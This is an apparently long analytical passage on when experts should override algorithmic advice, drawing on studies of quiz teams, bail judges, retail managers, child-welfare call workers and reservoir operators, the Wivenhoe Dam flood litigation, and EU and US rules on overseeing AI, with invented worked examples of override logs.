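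The same people can both miss correct advice and accept misleading advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two systems, then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, teams missed a correct suggestion 3.9 percent of the time and accepted a misleading one 1.7 percent of the time. The rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5 percent when one of the two systems repeated the team's wrong answer.

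How the machine presents its advice also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check factual claims, including 280 on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people working alone 71.3 percent. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found. When people with this evidence decided the 280 claims and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. This supports Miller's proposal to give experts evidence instead of a recommendation, at least where the machine is least reliable.

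### Workload, memory and blame

According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on machines too much. A manager is therefore most likely to follow bad advice during a storm, while watching the gates and answering calls. Having to account for decisions reduces this automation bias.

Visible mistakes push people the other way, especially if the machine repeats them. In part of the quiz, AI systems could answer on their own unless their team muted them. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their systems than they would have by leaving them on. But with hindsight, 73 percent of the decisions to mute came too late, while 18 percent came too early, by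 about ten questions in a twenty-question game.

Experts may also override advice to protect their reputation, as in the persuasion model in which weaker managers copy skilled ones. But fear of blame can also lead them to follow advice. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright argues that this happened because a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the decision turns out badly. A dam manager might follow advice to hold water for the same reason, even if they don't believe the advice.

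### Overrides in a retail chain, a court and a child-welfare office

The experiments above don't show how often overrides help in real work. Field studies do, although the best ones come from outside natural resources.

A car parts retailer used a model to choose which products each store should stock, and a few managers could override it. Researchers studied one product category, and their FM Magazine article, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, reports that managers overrode 48 percent of the recommendations and made the right decision in 53 percent of cases. They overrode when they probably shouldn't have in 38 percent of cases, and failed to override when they possibly should have in about 10 percent. The other cells of the table were calculated by subtraction, with small rounding errors.

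| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers followed | 42% | 10% |
| Managers overrode | 38% | 10% |

The managers would have been right in about 80 percent of cases if they had always followed the model. They overrode half of its wrong recommendations (10 of 20) and almost half of its right ones (38 of 80), so overall their overrides were only weakly related to whether the model was wrong.

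The researchers are more positive, having found that managers improved on the model for new products, which had little sales history, and for products with volatile demand. Both findings can be true, because the managers overrode the model only slightly more often for these products. The odds of an override were only 10 percent higher for a new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48 percent of recommendations for five-year-old parts, they would have overridden about 50 percent for new ones.

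Pressure from others made the overrides worse. Managers reduced the recommended stock in 7 percent of overrides at company-owned stores and 37 percent at independent stores, whose owners wanted to spend less. Managers at the independent stores often rejected products that would probably have sold. A dam manager who gets daily calls from farmers about their water may face similar pressure.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. Software scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations and 54 percent of those to detain. Because some judges are more lenient than others, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they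 compared the actual rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) with the rate expected if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. But the remaining 10 percent did better, so a ban on overrides would have made their decisions worse.

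The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had about as many years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey about how they set bail, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overestimated the importance of an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases after hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These comparisons suggest that a manager's reasons are more informative than seniority or the number of overrides, though they don't prove what makes a good judge.

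This evidence comes from one city, and there is little from elsewhere. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that judges often override the tools, but that few studies show when overriding helps.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. If one part of the score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault fed wrong values into some of the scores, creating a test of how workers respond to bad advice that no agency would have run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

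Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases the tool flagged in this way, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. The county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others, which is good evidence that the workers had recognised real need.

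The workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and they could still hear the call and find the correct values in the original records. So the study shows that people can compensate for faulty inputs when they can see the right ones. It provides less evidence about whether they can spot a mistake by a model whose inputs are correct. At a dam, the equivalent safeguard is to give the manager direct access to the gauge readings, not just the machine's summary of them.

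The retail managers, the better judges and the call workers all did well when they used relevant information that the machine lacked.

### Reservoir operators and farmers

Studies of reservoir operators mostly describe how they use forecasts and models, not how often the operators were right when they disagreed with them. In *River Forecast Application for Water Management*, Werner, Averyt and Owen (2013) asked 51 workshop participants, including water managers and forecasters, to run a simulated reservoir fed by melting snow. Participants set a release for each month, then saw the actual inflow and a new forecast. The aim was to finish with the fullest reservoir without letting it overflow.

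Of the 35 participants who had a wet year, only five avoided an overflow. The season's inflow was above the middle of the forecast range but well below the level with a forecast 10 percent chance of being exceeded. Most participants had planned for inflows near the middle of the range, with a small margin, and then waited. By the time the high inflows appeared, they could not release water fast enough.

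The result probably exaggerates the problem. The participant who ended with the fullest reservoir won a small prize, which encouraged risk-taking, and Werner and colleagues warn against generalising to all water managers. Real agencies have also acted early on such forecasts. *Challenges in Forecasting the 2011 Runoff Season in the Colorado Basin* (Werner and Yeager, 2013) reports that measures based on forecasts, together with cool weather, limited flood damage after a winter of exceptionally heavy snow.

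*Reservoir Operators React to Uncertainty in Snowmelt Runoff Forecasts* analyses 14 Californian river basins from 1985 to 2018 and finds that operators released less water in spring when the snowmelt forecast was more uncertain. Holding back water may be a reasonable precaution against a dry summer, but it leaves less room in the reservoirs for floodwater.

Operators may also give too much weight to the last disaster. *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2025) simulated several kinds of operator in a model inspired by Lake Mendocino. Simulated operators who followed the rules but gave extra weight to severe past events produced water levels closest to the lake's actual levels. Over time, such an operator adapts to drought by storing more water, which makes floods more likely. In the model, forecast-informed operation could offset this tendency.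 The match with actual levels doesn't prove that the real operators thought this way, since other habits could produce similar levels.

Reservoir operators have been slow to adopt software that recommends water releases. Pianosi, Dobson and Wagener (2020), in *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice*, surveyed ten companies that hold 88 percent of the stored water supply in England and Wales. All of them had rule curves, which set target water levels through the year, but most used these informally and relied heavily on expert judgment. One consultant said clients followed the curves "rigidly or not at all". Only two companies reported using real-time optimisation, and the researchers suspect both meant software that divides water among sources.

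This isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. Another consultant pointed out that optimised plans assume a system in perfect working order, which makes them too risky. A manager who knows that a valve sticks has a good reason to depart from such a plan. A company would have to record both the plan and the manager's override, and compare the results, to tell good reasons from aversion.

When a farmer disagrees with advice on fertiliser or irrigation, applying too little is easier to notice than applying too much. A crop with too little nitrogen turns pale, while surplus nitrogen can wash away unnoticed. A farmer who learns only from visible mistakes may therefore come to apply more than the machine recommends, even when its advice is right. But unlike dam managers, farmers can try both options at once by treating a few strips of a field as the machine recommends, treating the rest as they prefer,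 and comparing the harvests.

### What to record

A log needs five entries for each decision. The example is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Own judgment, before seeing the advice | Release water tonight; peak inflow of 200 m³/s |
| Machine's advice | Hold; peak inflow of 140 m³/s |
| Action | Released water |
| Reason | Upstream dam has a damaged gate and must empty its reservoir; confirmed by phone at 17:40 |
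| Outcome and its date | Peak inflow of 190 m³/s, measured on 14 March; holding would have caused a spill |

The manager should write down the reason for an override before the outcome is known, because hindsight makes a vague worry look like a clear warning. Staff also have to record when the manager followed advice despite disagreeing with it, because a log of overrides alone can't reveal automation bias. A short note on cases of agreement is useful too, since the manager and the machine may make the same mistakes.

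### Two hundred disagreements

The manager in the invented reservoir case disagrees with the machine about routine daily releases much more often than about storms. Suppose a log of these routine decisions contains 200 disagreements, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager followed | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Manager overrode | 84 | 36 | 120 |
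| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The manager's final decision was right in 104 cases (68 + 36), or 52 percent. If the manager had always followed the machine, the decision would have been right in 152 cases, or 76 percent. A supervisor who looked only at these totals might forbid overrides.

The manager overrode 75 percent of the wrong advice (36 of 48) but also 55 percent of the right advice (84 of 152). If the overrides were unrelated to the machine's mistakes, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 1.5 percent of such logs, by a chi-square test. So the manager has some ability to tell good advice from bad but overrides too often. People who received advice in the tie-break study had a similar problem. They rejected 80 percent of wrong advice but accepted only 34 percent of right advice.

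The manager's ability isn't enough here because the advice is right about three times as often as it is wrong. Overriding 55 percent of the right advice produces 84 mistakes, more than twice the 36 successes from overriding 75 percent of the wrong advice.

The recorded reasons show which overrides to keep.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Manager right |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fault in an input | 12 | 10 |
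| Confirmed fact that the machine lacked | 18 | 12 |
| Machine had recently been wrong | 30 | 4 |
| General experience or a feeling | 60 | 10 |

If the manager had overridden the machine only for the first two reasons, he or she would have made 30 overrides, 22 of them right. The machine was right in 144 of the other 170 cases. That makes 166 correct decisions, or 83 percent, which is better than either the manager's own record or always following the machine. Because this rule was tested on the same cases it came from, the manager should write it down and check it against next year's log.

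The third reason is a clear case of algorithm aversion. A recent mistake justifies an override only if the fault that caused it is still present, and the manager should then name that fault.

### When the two errors differ in cost

Suppose instead that the 200 disagreements had been about storms and the machine had advised holding every time. Wrongly holding still costs 40 million, and wrongly releasing 10 million.

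| Policy | Correct decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 152 | 1,920 million |
| Always override | 48 | 1,520 million |
| Manager's actual decisions | 104 | 1,320 million |
| Override only for the two confirmed reasons | 166 | 1,120 million |

Always following the machine is now the worst policy, although the machine is right more often than the manager. It was right in 70 percent of the cases the manager overrode, below the 80 percent needed to justify following it, so these overrides saved money on average. But overrides based on a recent mistake or a general feeling lost money, because the machine was right in more than 80 percent of those cases. An auditor should weight each mistake by its cost before deciding that a manager overrides too often.

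### Outcomes that nobody sees

Often the log can't show what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe whether that person would have missed a court date if released. Angelova and colleagues calculated that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes that none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

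The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges released many defendants of the kind that strict judges detained, so the researchers could see how such defendants behaved after release. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for many risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. Judges averaged about 600 cases each, yet most estimates were too imprecise to judge individual performance reliably, so a supervisor should be very careful about ranking dam managers on forty storms each.

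Suppose a forester overrides a model's "healthy" grade and fells 50 stands of spruce. Staff inspect 20 of them and find beetles in eight. Nobody checks the other 30, so the forester was right in at least eight cases and at most 38 (16 to 76 percent). Marking the unchecked stands as successes would make the log worthless. Inspecting a random sample of the felled trees would narrow the range at little cost. If several foresters share the work on a rota unrelated to the trees' condition, the organisation can also compare strict foresters with lenient ones, as the researchers did with judges.

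When staff think the machine's recommendation and their own choice are about equally good, and neither could cause serious harm, they can toss a coin to decide between them. After enough tosses, the log contains a fair comparison of following the advice and overriding it.

The results of a fish quota may take years to appear. Staff should record in the log, in advance, which survey they will use to judge whether the biologist or the machine was right, and when, so that nobody can pick the year that suits their side. In the meantime, they can compare the biologist's and the machine's yearly forecasts with each new survey, though an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a good quota.

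Disasters are also too rare to be the only measure. *Models and Realities of Reservoir Operation* notes that clear operational failures may occur too seldom to estimate safety margins reliably. A dam manager may see one serious flood in a career, but can record after every storm how close the water came to the spillway.

### Testing whether the expert adds information

An expert can be less accurate than a machine and still know something that it doesn't. Where both have forecast a number, staff can test this with a regression:

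outcome = a + b × machine's forecast + c × expert's forecast.

The values of a, b and c are those that best fit the past outcomes. If c is clearly above zero, the expert's forecast contains useful information that the machine's lacks. Suppose the reservoir log gives c = 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a standard error of 0.15, the same estimate would be weak evidence. As with the disagreement record, the expert must have written each forecast before seeing the machine's.

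Angelova and colleagues tested decisions differently, by building a model that predicted the judges' own choices from the recorded information available to the original algorithm. Such a model reproduces a judge's habits but leaves out anything the judge noticed outside the record. The better judges outperformed the model, which suggests that their private information helped. Weaker judges did worse than the model, so whatever they added to the recorded facts mostly made their decisions less consistent.

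A dam manager who got the second result would do better to write down their usual rule and stick to it, even without help from a machine. But the test needs many decisions, and a small dam probably won't face enough storms to provide them. The test therefore suits routine releases, or an agency that can pool the logs of several similar dams.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A manager who follows the machine every time gets no practice at judging a storm. This does no harm while the system works, but if the gauges fail, the manager will have to decide alone. New staff may never learn the skill at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who started after the risk tool arrived would have caught its faulty scores as well as those who started before it, but they can't tell from their data.

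The manager gets some practice by writing down a judgment before seeing the advice and later comparing it with the outcome. Staff can also use these written judgments to measure a loss of skill. Suppose the manager's own judgments were right for 75 percent of storms in the first years and only 65 percent later. If the machine's accuracy fell by the same amount, the later storms were probably harder to judge. If the machine's accuracy stayed at 85 percent, the manager's skill may have declined.

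Carelessness could produce the same result, because someone who expects the machine to supply the answer has little reason to think hard. Staff can distinguish carelessness from a loss of skill by turning off the advice on some low-risk days, so that the manager has to act on their own judgment. If accuracy recovers on those days, the problem is effort rather than skill.

Practice can also change how much help people need. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people improved until even the evidence-only display no longer helped them, and displays that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A log from a manager's first year with a system is therefore weak evidence of how much advice they need in their fifth year.

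## Who may override and who answers for the result

An organisation can use a log to check whether a manager's overrides help, but it also has to decide who may override and who answers for the result if that person is wrong. Australian courts examined both questions after a flood in Brisbane in January 2011, when four engineers had to decide how far to act on forecasts of heavy rain. The forecasts came from the weather models of the time, not from machine learning, and no machine recommended releasing water. But the engineers could not check the forecasts themselves, and a trial judge later thought they had given them too little weight.

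### What the dam's manual required

Wivenhoe Dam stands on the Brisbane River upstream of the city. Its lake stores drinking water up to a level of 67 metres and holds back floods above that. If the lake rises just above 75.7 metres, the first of three earth embankments is designed to wash away, which saves the dam but releases water that nobody can stop. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, so the city can flood even with the dam's gates shut.

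The engineers worked from a manual that they had largely written themselves. According to the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the manual put the safety of the dam first, then keeping the city dry, then keeping rural bridges open. The predicted peak level of the lake determined which of these the engineers should focus on. Up to 68.5 metres, they could concentrate on the bridges. Between 68.5 and 74 metres, they had to protect the city by keeping the flow at Moggill, a gauge just upstream of it, below 4,000 cubic metres per second. Above 74 metres, they had to protect the dam, even if that meant flooding the city.

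Under the manual, the engineers had to predict the level using "the best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time". The national weather bureau supplied two main rainfall forecasts. One covered the next 24 hours over the dams' catchments. The other combined forecasts from several countries' weather services and covered up to eight days, but gave wide ranges on a coarse map and no probabilities. Michael Manton, a meteorologist who gave evidence, thought the forecasts were too unreliable to play a significant part in deciding releases, but accepted that the engineers should have taken the one-day and four-day forecasts into account.

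Where the rain would fall mattered as much as the amount. Rain above the dam was a reason to release water early, but rain below it was a reason to hold water back, because a release takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill and might arrive with the flood from the lower tributaries.

### From small releases to a forced one

The engineers ended an earlier flood operation on 2 January and began a new one on 6 January. They opened the main gates on the afternoon of 7 January, then kept releases low enough to keep two large bridges open.

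| Time | Four-day rain forecast (mm) | Inflow (m³/s) | Release (m³/s) | Lake level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January, 11:00 | 50–150 | 2,225 | 50 | 67.81 |
| 8 January, 11:00 | 100–300 | 1,399 | 1,085 | 68.59 |
| 9 January, 11:00 | 75–300 | 1,646 | 1,332 | 68.54 |
| 10 January, 11:00 | 75–225 | 8,059 | 2,044 | 71.95 |
| 11 January, 10:00 | 40–120 | 9,606 | 3,533 | 74.10 |
| 11 January, 19:00 | – | 6,876 | 7,464 | 74.97 |

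They read the forecasts, but mostly ran their computer model of the river on rain that had already fallen. On the morning of 9 January one of them, Terry Malone, estimated that forecast rain could send between 500 million and 1 billion cubic metres of water into the lake over three days, but he added that the rain "may or may not eventuate". That afternoon all four conferred and kept releases at about 1,400 cubic metres per second.

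That morning's 24-hour forecast was for 40 to 60 millimetres of rain. Over the next day, 210 millimetres fell on the catchment of the smaller dam upstream and 124 on the upper Brisbane River. An engineer who relied only on that forecast, the most accurate type, would have been badly misled. The vaguer four-day forecast had allowed for far more rain.

By 11 January the engineers had no good choice left. Inflow peaked at about 11,600 cubic metres per second early that afternoon, and they raised the release to about 7,460 by evening to keep the lake from reaching the embankments. The released water joined the flood from the lower tributaries and flooded large parts of Brisbane and neighbouring Ipswich. Releases from the dam made up between 39 and 51 percent of the peak flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019). The tributaries alone would still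 have caused some flooding, though less than occurred.

### The finding of negligence in 2019

A sporting goods store, Rodriguez & Sons, sued the dam's owner, Seqwater, on behalf of more than 6,000 flood victims. It also sued two other employers of the engineers, the company SunWater and the State of Queensland. The Supreme Court of New South Wales heard the case and applied Queensland law. Its judgment, *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), lists hearings from December 2017 to March 2019.

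The judge, Robert Beech-Jones, applied the ordinary standard of care and asked what a reasonably competent flood engineer would have done. He found that the manual required engineers to use forecasts to choose a strategy and to guide releases. In his view, a 24-hour forecast was too short for planning at a dam of this size, so they had to use the four-day forecast as well, though not the eight-day one. He also found that the engineers had given the bridges priority over the city.

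One criticism was that they had used the forecasts selectively. He concluded that they had in effect assumed that no forecast rain would fall above the dam, while allowing for forecast rain below it. Both assumptions favoured smaller releases. The court's summary describes the result as "systemic failures" to apply the manual, not reasonable mistakes made under pressure.

The judge accepted three simulations by the plaintiff's expert, the civil engineer Christensen, as showing what competent engineers would have done. In the earliest, the gates stayed open from 2 January and the lake fell to 63.79 metres by 9 January, more than three metres below its normal full level, and the store would have stayed dry. The judge later assigned 50 percent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 percent to SunWater and 20 percent to the state.

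Barry Nilsson's *Court finds dam operators liable for causing the Brisbane floods* reports that the state decided not to appeal. SunWater and the state then settled with the flood victims, and the court approved that settlement on 4 May 2021, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn. Only Seqwater took its appeal to a hearing.

### Why the appeal succeeded

In September 2021 three appeal judges set aside the finding against Seqwater. They rejected its argument that the engineers could base releases only on rain that had already fallen. They agreed with Beech-Jones that the manual required the engineers to use forecasts, including the four-day one, but left them to judge how much weight to give a forecast.

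The appeal judges' first reason for the reversal was that Christensen had predicted the lake's peak as if nobody would release water during the forecast period. Beech-Jones thought the manual required this, because otherwise the predicted level would depend on the planned releases and the permitted releases would depend on the predicted level. The appeal judges replied that engineers normally handle this circularity by running the model repeatedly, and that no witness had encountered a flood system that ignored releases.

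A rough calculation from the judgment's figures shows how much the assumption matters. On the morning of 9 January, the lake had room for about 740 million cubic metres before it reached 74 metres. Malone's upper estimate of 1 billion would have exceeded that, but three days of releases at the current rate would have removed about 345 million, leaving the lake just below 74 metres. The engineers should therefore already have been protecting the dam if the assumption applied, but otherwise they could still hope to protect the city, provided flows in the tributaries allowed them to keep releasing water. The findings of breach for 6 to 9 January depended on the assumption, so they failed when it did.

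The second reason was the standard of care. Section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. Beech-Jones had held that the section did not apply, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that it did. The court distinguished three levels of conduct. An error of judgment that some engineers would have avoided is not negligent. Conduct that a reasonable engineer would have avoided is ordinary negligence, but a public authority is liable only if its conduct was unreasonable enough to lose the protection of section 36.

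Malone conceded in the witness box that, given what he knew at 11:00 on 9 January, the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The appeal judges accepted that he had conceded this but still found no liability, because the plaintiff had to prove that every other dam operator would have rejected his conduct, and no witness had testified to that.

The judges also warned against hindsight, since for most of 9 January it was not clear that the city would flood. The High Court of Australia later refused permission for a further appeal, so the 2021 ruling stands, though this does not mean that the High Court endorsed its reasoning.

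### What the rulings mean for ignoring a forecast

Both courts found that these engineers had to consider the forecasts, and an engineer who never opened the four-day forecast would have had a much weaker defence. The rulings don't give managers a right to ignore forecasts or a duty to act on every one. Managers have wide discretion between those extremes, but their reasons for discounting a forecast matter.

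Public authorities in Queensland have more of that latitude than most other managers. Crown Law, the state's own lawyers, says in its note *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* that the decision gives authorities greater scope to defend negligence claims. A private forestry company that rejected a model's warning could not rely on section 36, and neither could an authority in a jurisdiction without a similar law.

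The case is also an uncertain guide to machine learning. The bureau's forecasts were familiar and had known weaknesses, and Malone could phone the bureau to ask about them, as he did on 9 January. A court might expect less reliance on a new system with no local record, or more reliance on one that had repeatedly proved right in disagreements, but no judge in the Brisbane case had to decide either point.

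### European rules on overseeing AI

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

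Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, check that any input data they control are relevant, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That may cover one storm season for a reservoir, but the effects of a fish quota may take years to appear, so a fishery manager who wants a disagreement record needs to keep the data longer.

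The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of water supply. A system that controls pressure in a water network to prevent a dangerous failure is a fairly clear example. The hypothetical reservoir is a harder case, because its system recommends releases for both irrigation and flood protection, and flood protection is not on the list. A river forecast used only for planning would probably not be covered.

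The list does not name fishing quotas, timber harvests, beetle maps or greenhouse controls, although AI used as a safety component in regulated machinery can be high-risk by another route. It therefore omits some decisions with permanent consequences. An AI system that recommends a fishing quota could contribute to the collapse of a stock without being subject to Article 14, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their risks to people's health, safety and rights.

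The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European water company can therefore still choose its own form of oversight, but a system it buys now will probably be in use when the duties begin.

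### The American memorandum

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. It defines a use as *high-impact* when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as safety or critical infrastructure, and it presumes that uses in safety-critical functions at dams are high-impact. The presumption could affect the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, but the memorandum doesn't bind a town or an irrigation district that runs its own dam.

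There is no general category for environmental management. An AI system that advises on logging on federal land or fishing in federal waters would have to meet the general test, and an agency could argue that the system's output is only one consideration among several. It could make the same argument about a dam where staff weigh an AI forecast against their own.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum gave them a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver.

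Both the Act and the memorandum require that someone be able to override the machine's advice, but neither specifies when a manager should do so. The requirement is of little use if the person able to override is asleep or believes that only a superior may decide.

### Authority at night

Wivenhoe's manual put a duty engineer in charge of each shift, under the general direction of a senior engineer. To depart from the manual's procedures, the senior engineer had to try to contact Seqwater's chairperson and the head of a government department. The engineers at one stage considered departing from the procedures but never did.

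The arrangement left it unclear what a duty engineer could do alone. When John Tibaldi took over on the night of 8 January, he followed the strategy the senior engineer had already set. Malone had growing doubts the next day but waited for the afternoon meeting. The appeal judges thought it unrealistic to expect him to flood the bridges on his own authority. The senior engineer worked for SunWater, so Seqwater did not have to answer for his decisions. Seqwater's own engineers, Tibaldi and Malone, were excused partly because they had followed him.

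A dam's owner can avoid this by naming one person for each shift and writing down which actions that person may take alone. The owner of the invented reservoir might let the night manager release up to half the water without asking anyone, but not hold the lake above a set level when a large storm is forecast. The limits depend on how dangerous the action is, whatever the machine recommends.

The rule also has to cover unanswered calls. Shortly after noon on 10 January, the engineers decided to put the dam's safety ahead of the city. They rang Brisbane's council at 12:33, left messages, and reached it only at 14:30. If a night manager needs approval, the rule should specify how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers.

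### When a second signature helps

The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, not for systems used to manage water. A dam owner who wants a second person to sign off has to weigh the mistakes this prevents against the time it takes.

Suppose a full release at the invented reservoir takes 24 hours and an extreme storm is exactly 24 hours away. By the earlier figures, releasing half the water has an expected loss of 9.7 million and releasing all of it 3.3 million. The second half of the release takes 12 hours, so each hour of delay adds about 0.53 million to the expected loss on average, and waiting three hours for a signature before starting adds about 1.6 million. If the night manager may start at once and needs the signature only for the second half, the same wait adds nothing, because the signature arrives while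 the first half is still being released.

A second person's signature adds little if they merely join a consensus. The appeal judges counted the agreement of four experienced people in the engineers' favour. That makes sense in law, since a view shared by four experts is unlikely to be one that no authority could hold. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the coming flood, because the four had discussed the problem together and were following one strategy. A manager who holds a meeting mainly for legal protection may lose a more useful independent second opinion.

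Many organisations require a signature only for overrides. One child-welfare hotline required one when workers wanted to leave a high-scoring case uninvestigated. This is reasonable where ignoring a warning is the dangerous choice. But at a reservoir where the machine recommends holding water, the same rule would make it harder to release water, which is the safer action.

### How blame shifts the threshold

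Liability can distort the choice in the same way. When the machine advises holding, the hypothetical manager should follow it only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be right, because a flood costs 40 million and a shortage 10 million. Suppose the manager also fears dismissal or a lawsuit as much as a public loss of 50 million. He or she then adds 50 million to the loss from whichever mistake could lead to that penalty.

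| Mistakes that bring the penalty | Calculation | Manager's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / (40 + 10) | 80% |
| Wrong overrides only | 40 / (40 + 60) | 40% |
| Wrongly following only | 90 / (90 + 10) | 90% |
| Both, equally | 90 / (90 + 60) | 60% |

With the usual 75 percent record, the public would be better off if the manager released the water, but a manager who is punished only for overrides will hold it. The bail judges who became more lenient when a recommendation shielded them from blame seem to have responded to a similar incentive.

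Punishing the manager only for wrongly following the machine creates the opposite problem. The manager would override the machine to avoid blame even if it were 85 percent likely to be right and should be followed. Punishing both mistakes equally would lead the manager to hold the water when the machine is 75 percent likely to be right, because the penalty for a dry summer would be the same as for a flooded town. Penalties must be proportional to the harm to keep the threshold at 80 percent.

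Queensland's law contained a version of the one-sided rule. It protected dam owners who followed an approved flood manual honestly and without negligence, and passed any liability to the state. The negligence condition weakens the incentive to follow the manual blindly, since doing so may itself be negligent. But if an agency wrote a machine's recommendations into such a manual, its staff would have a legal reason to follow them even when they knew a gauge was broken.

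Section 36 treats the two mistakes more evenly, because it protects an authority from liability for almost any error in either direction. But flood victims may go uncompensated for conduct that would be negligent in a private company. A government could pay them from a public fund regardless of fault, and review the manager's decision separately. The reviewers should work from the note the manager wrote before the storm and the forecasts available that night, and should read both before they learn how high the river rose.
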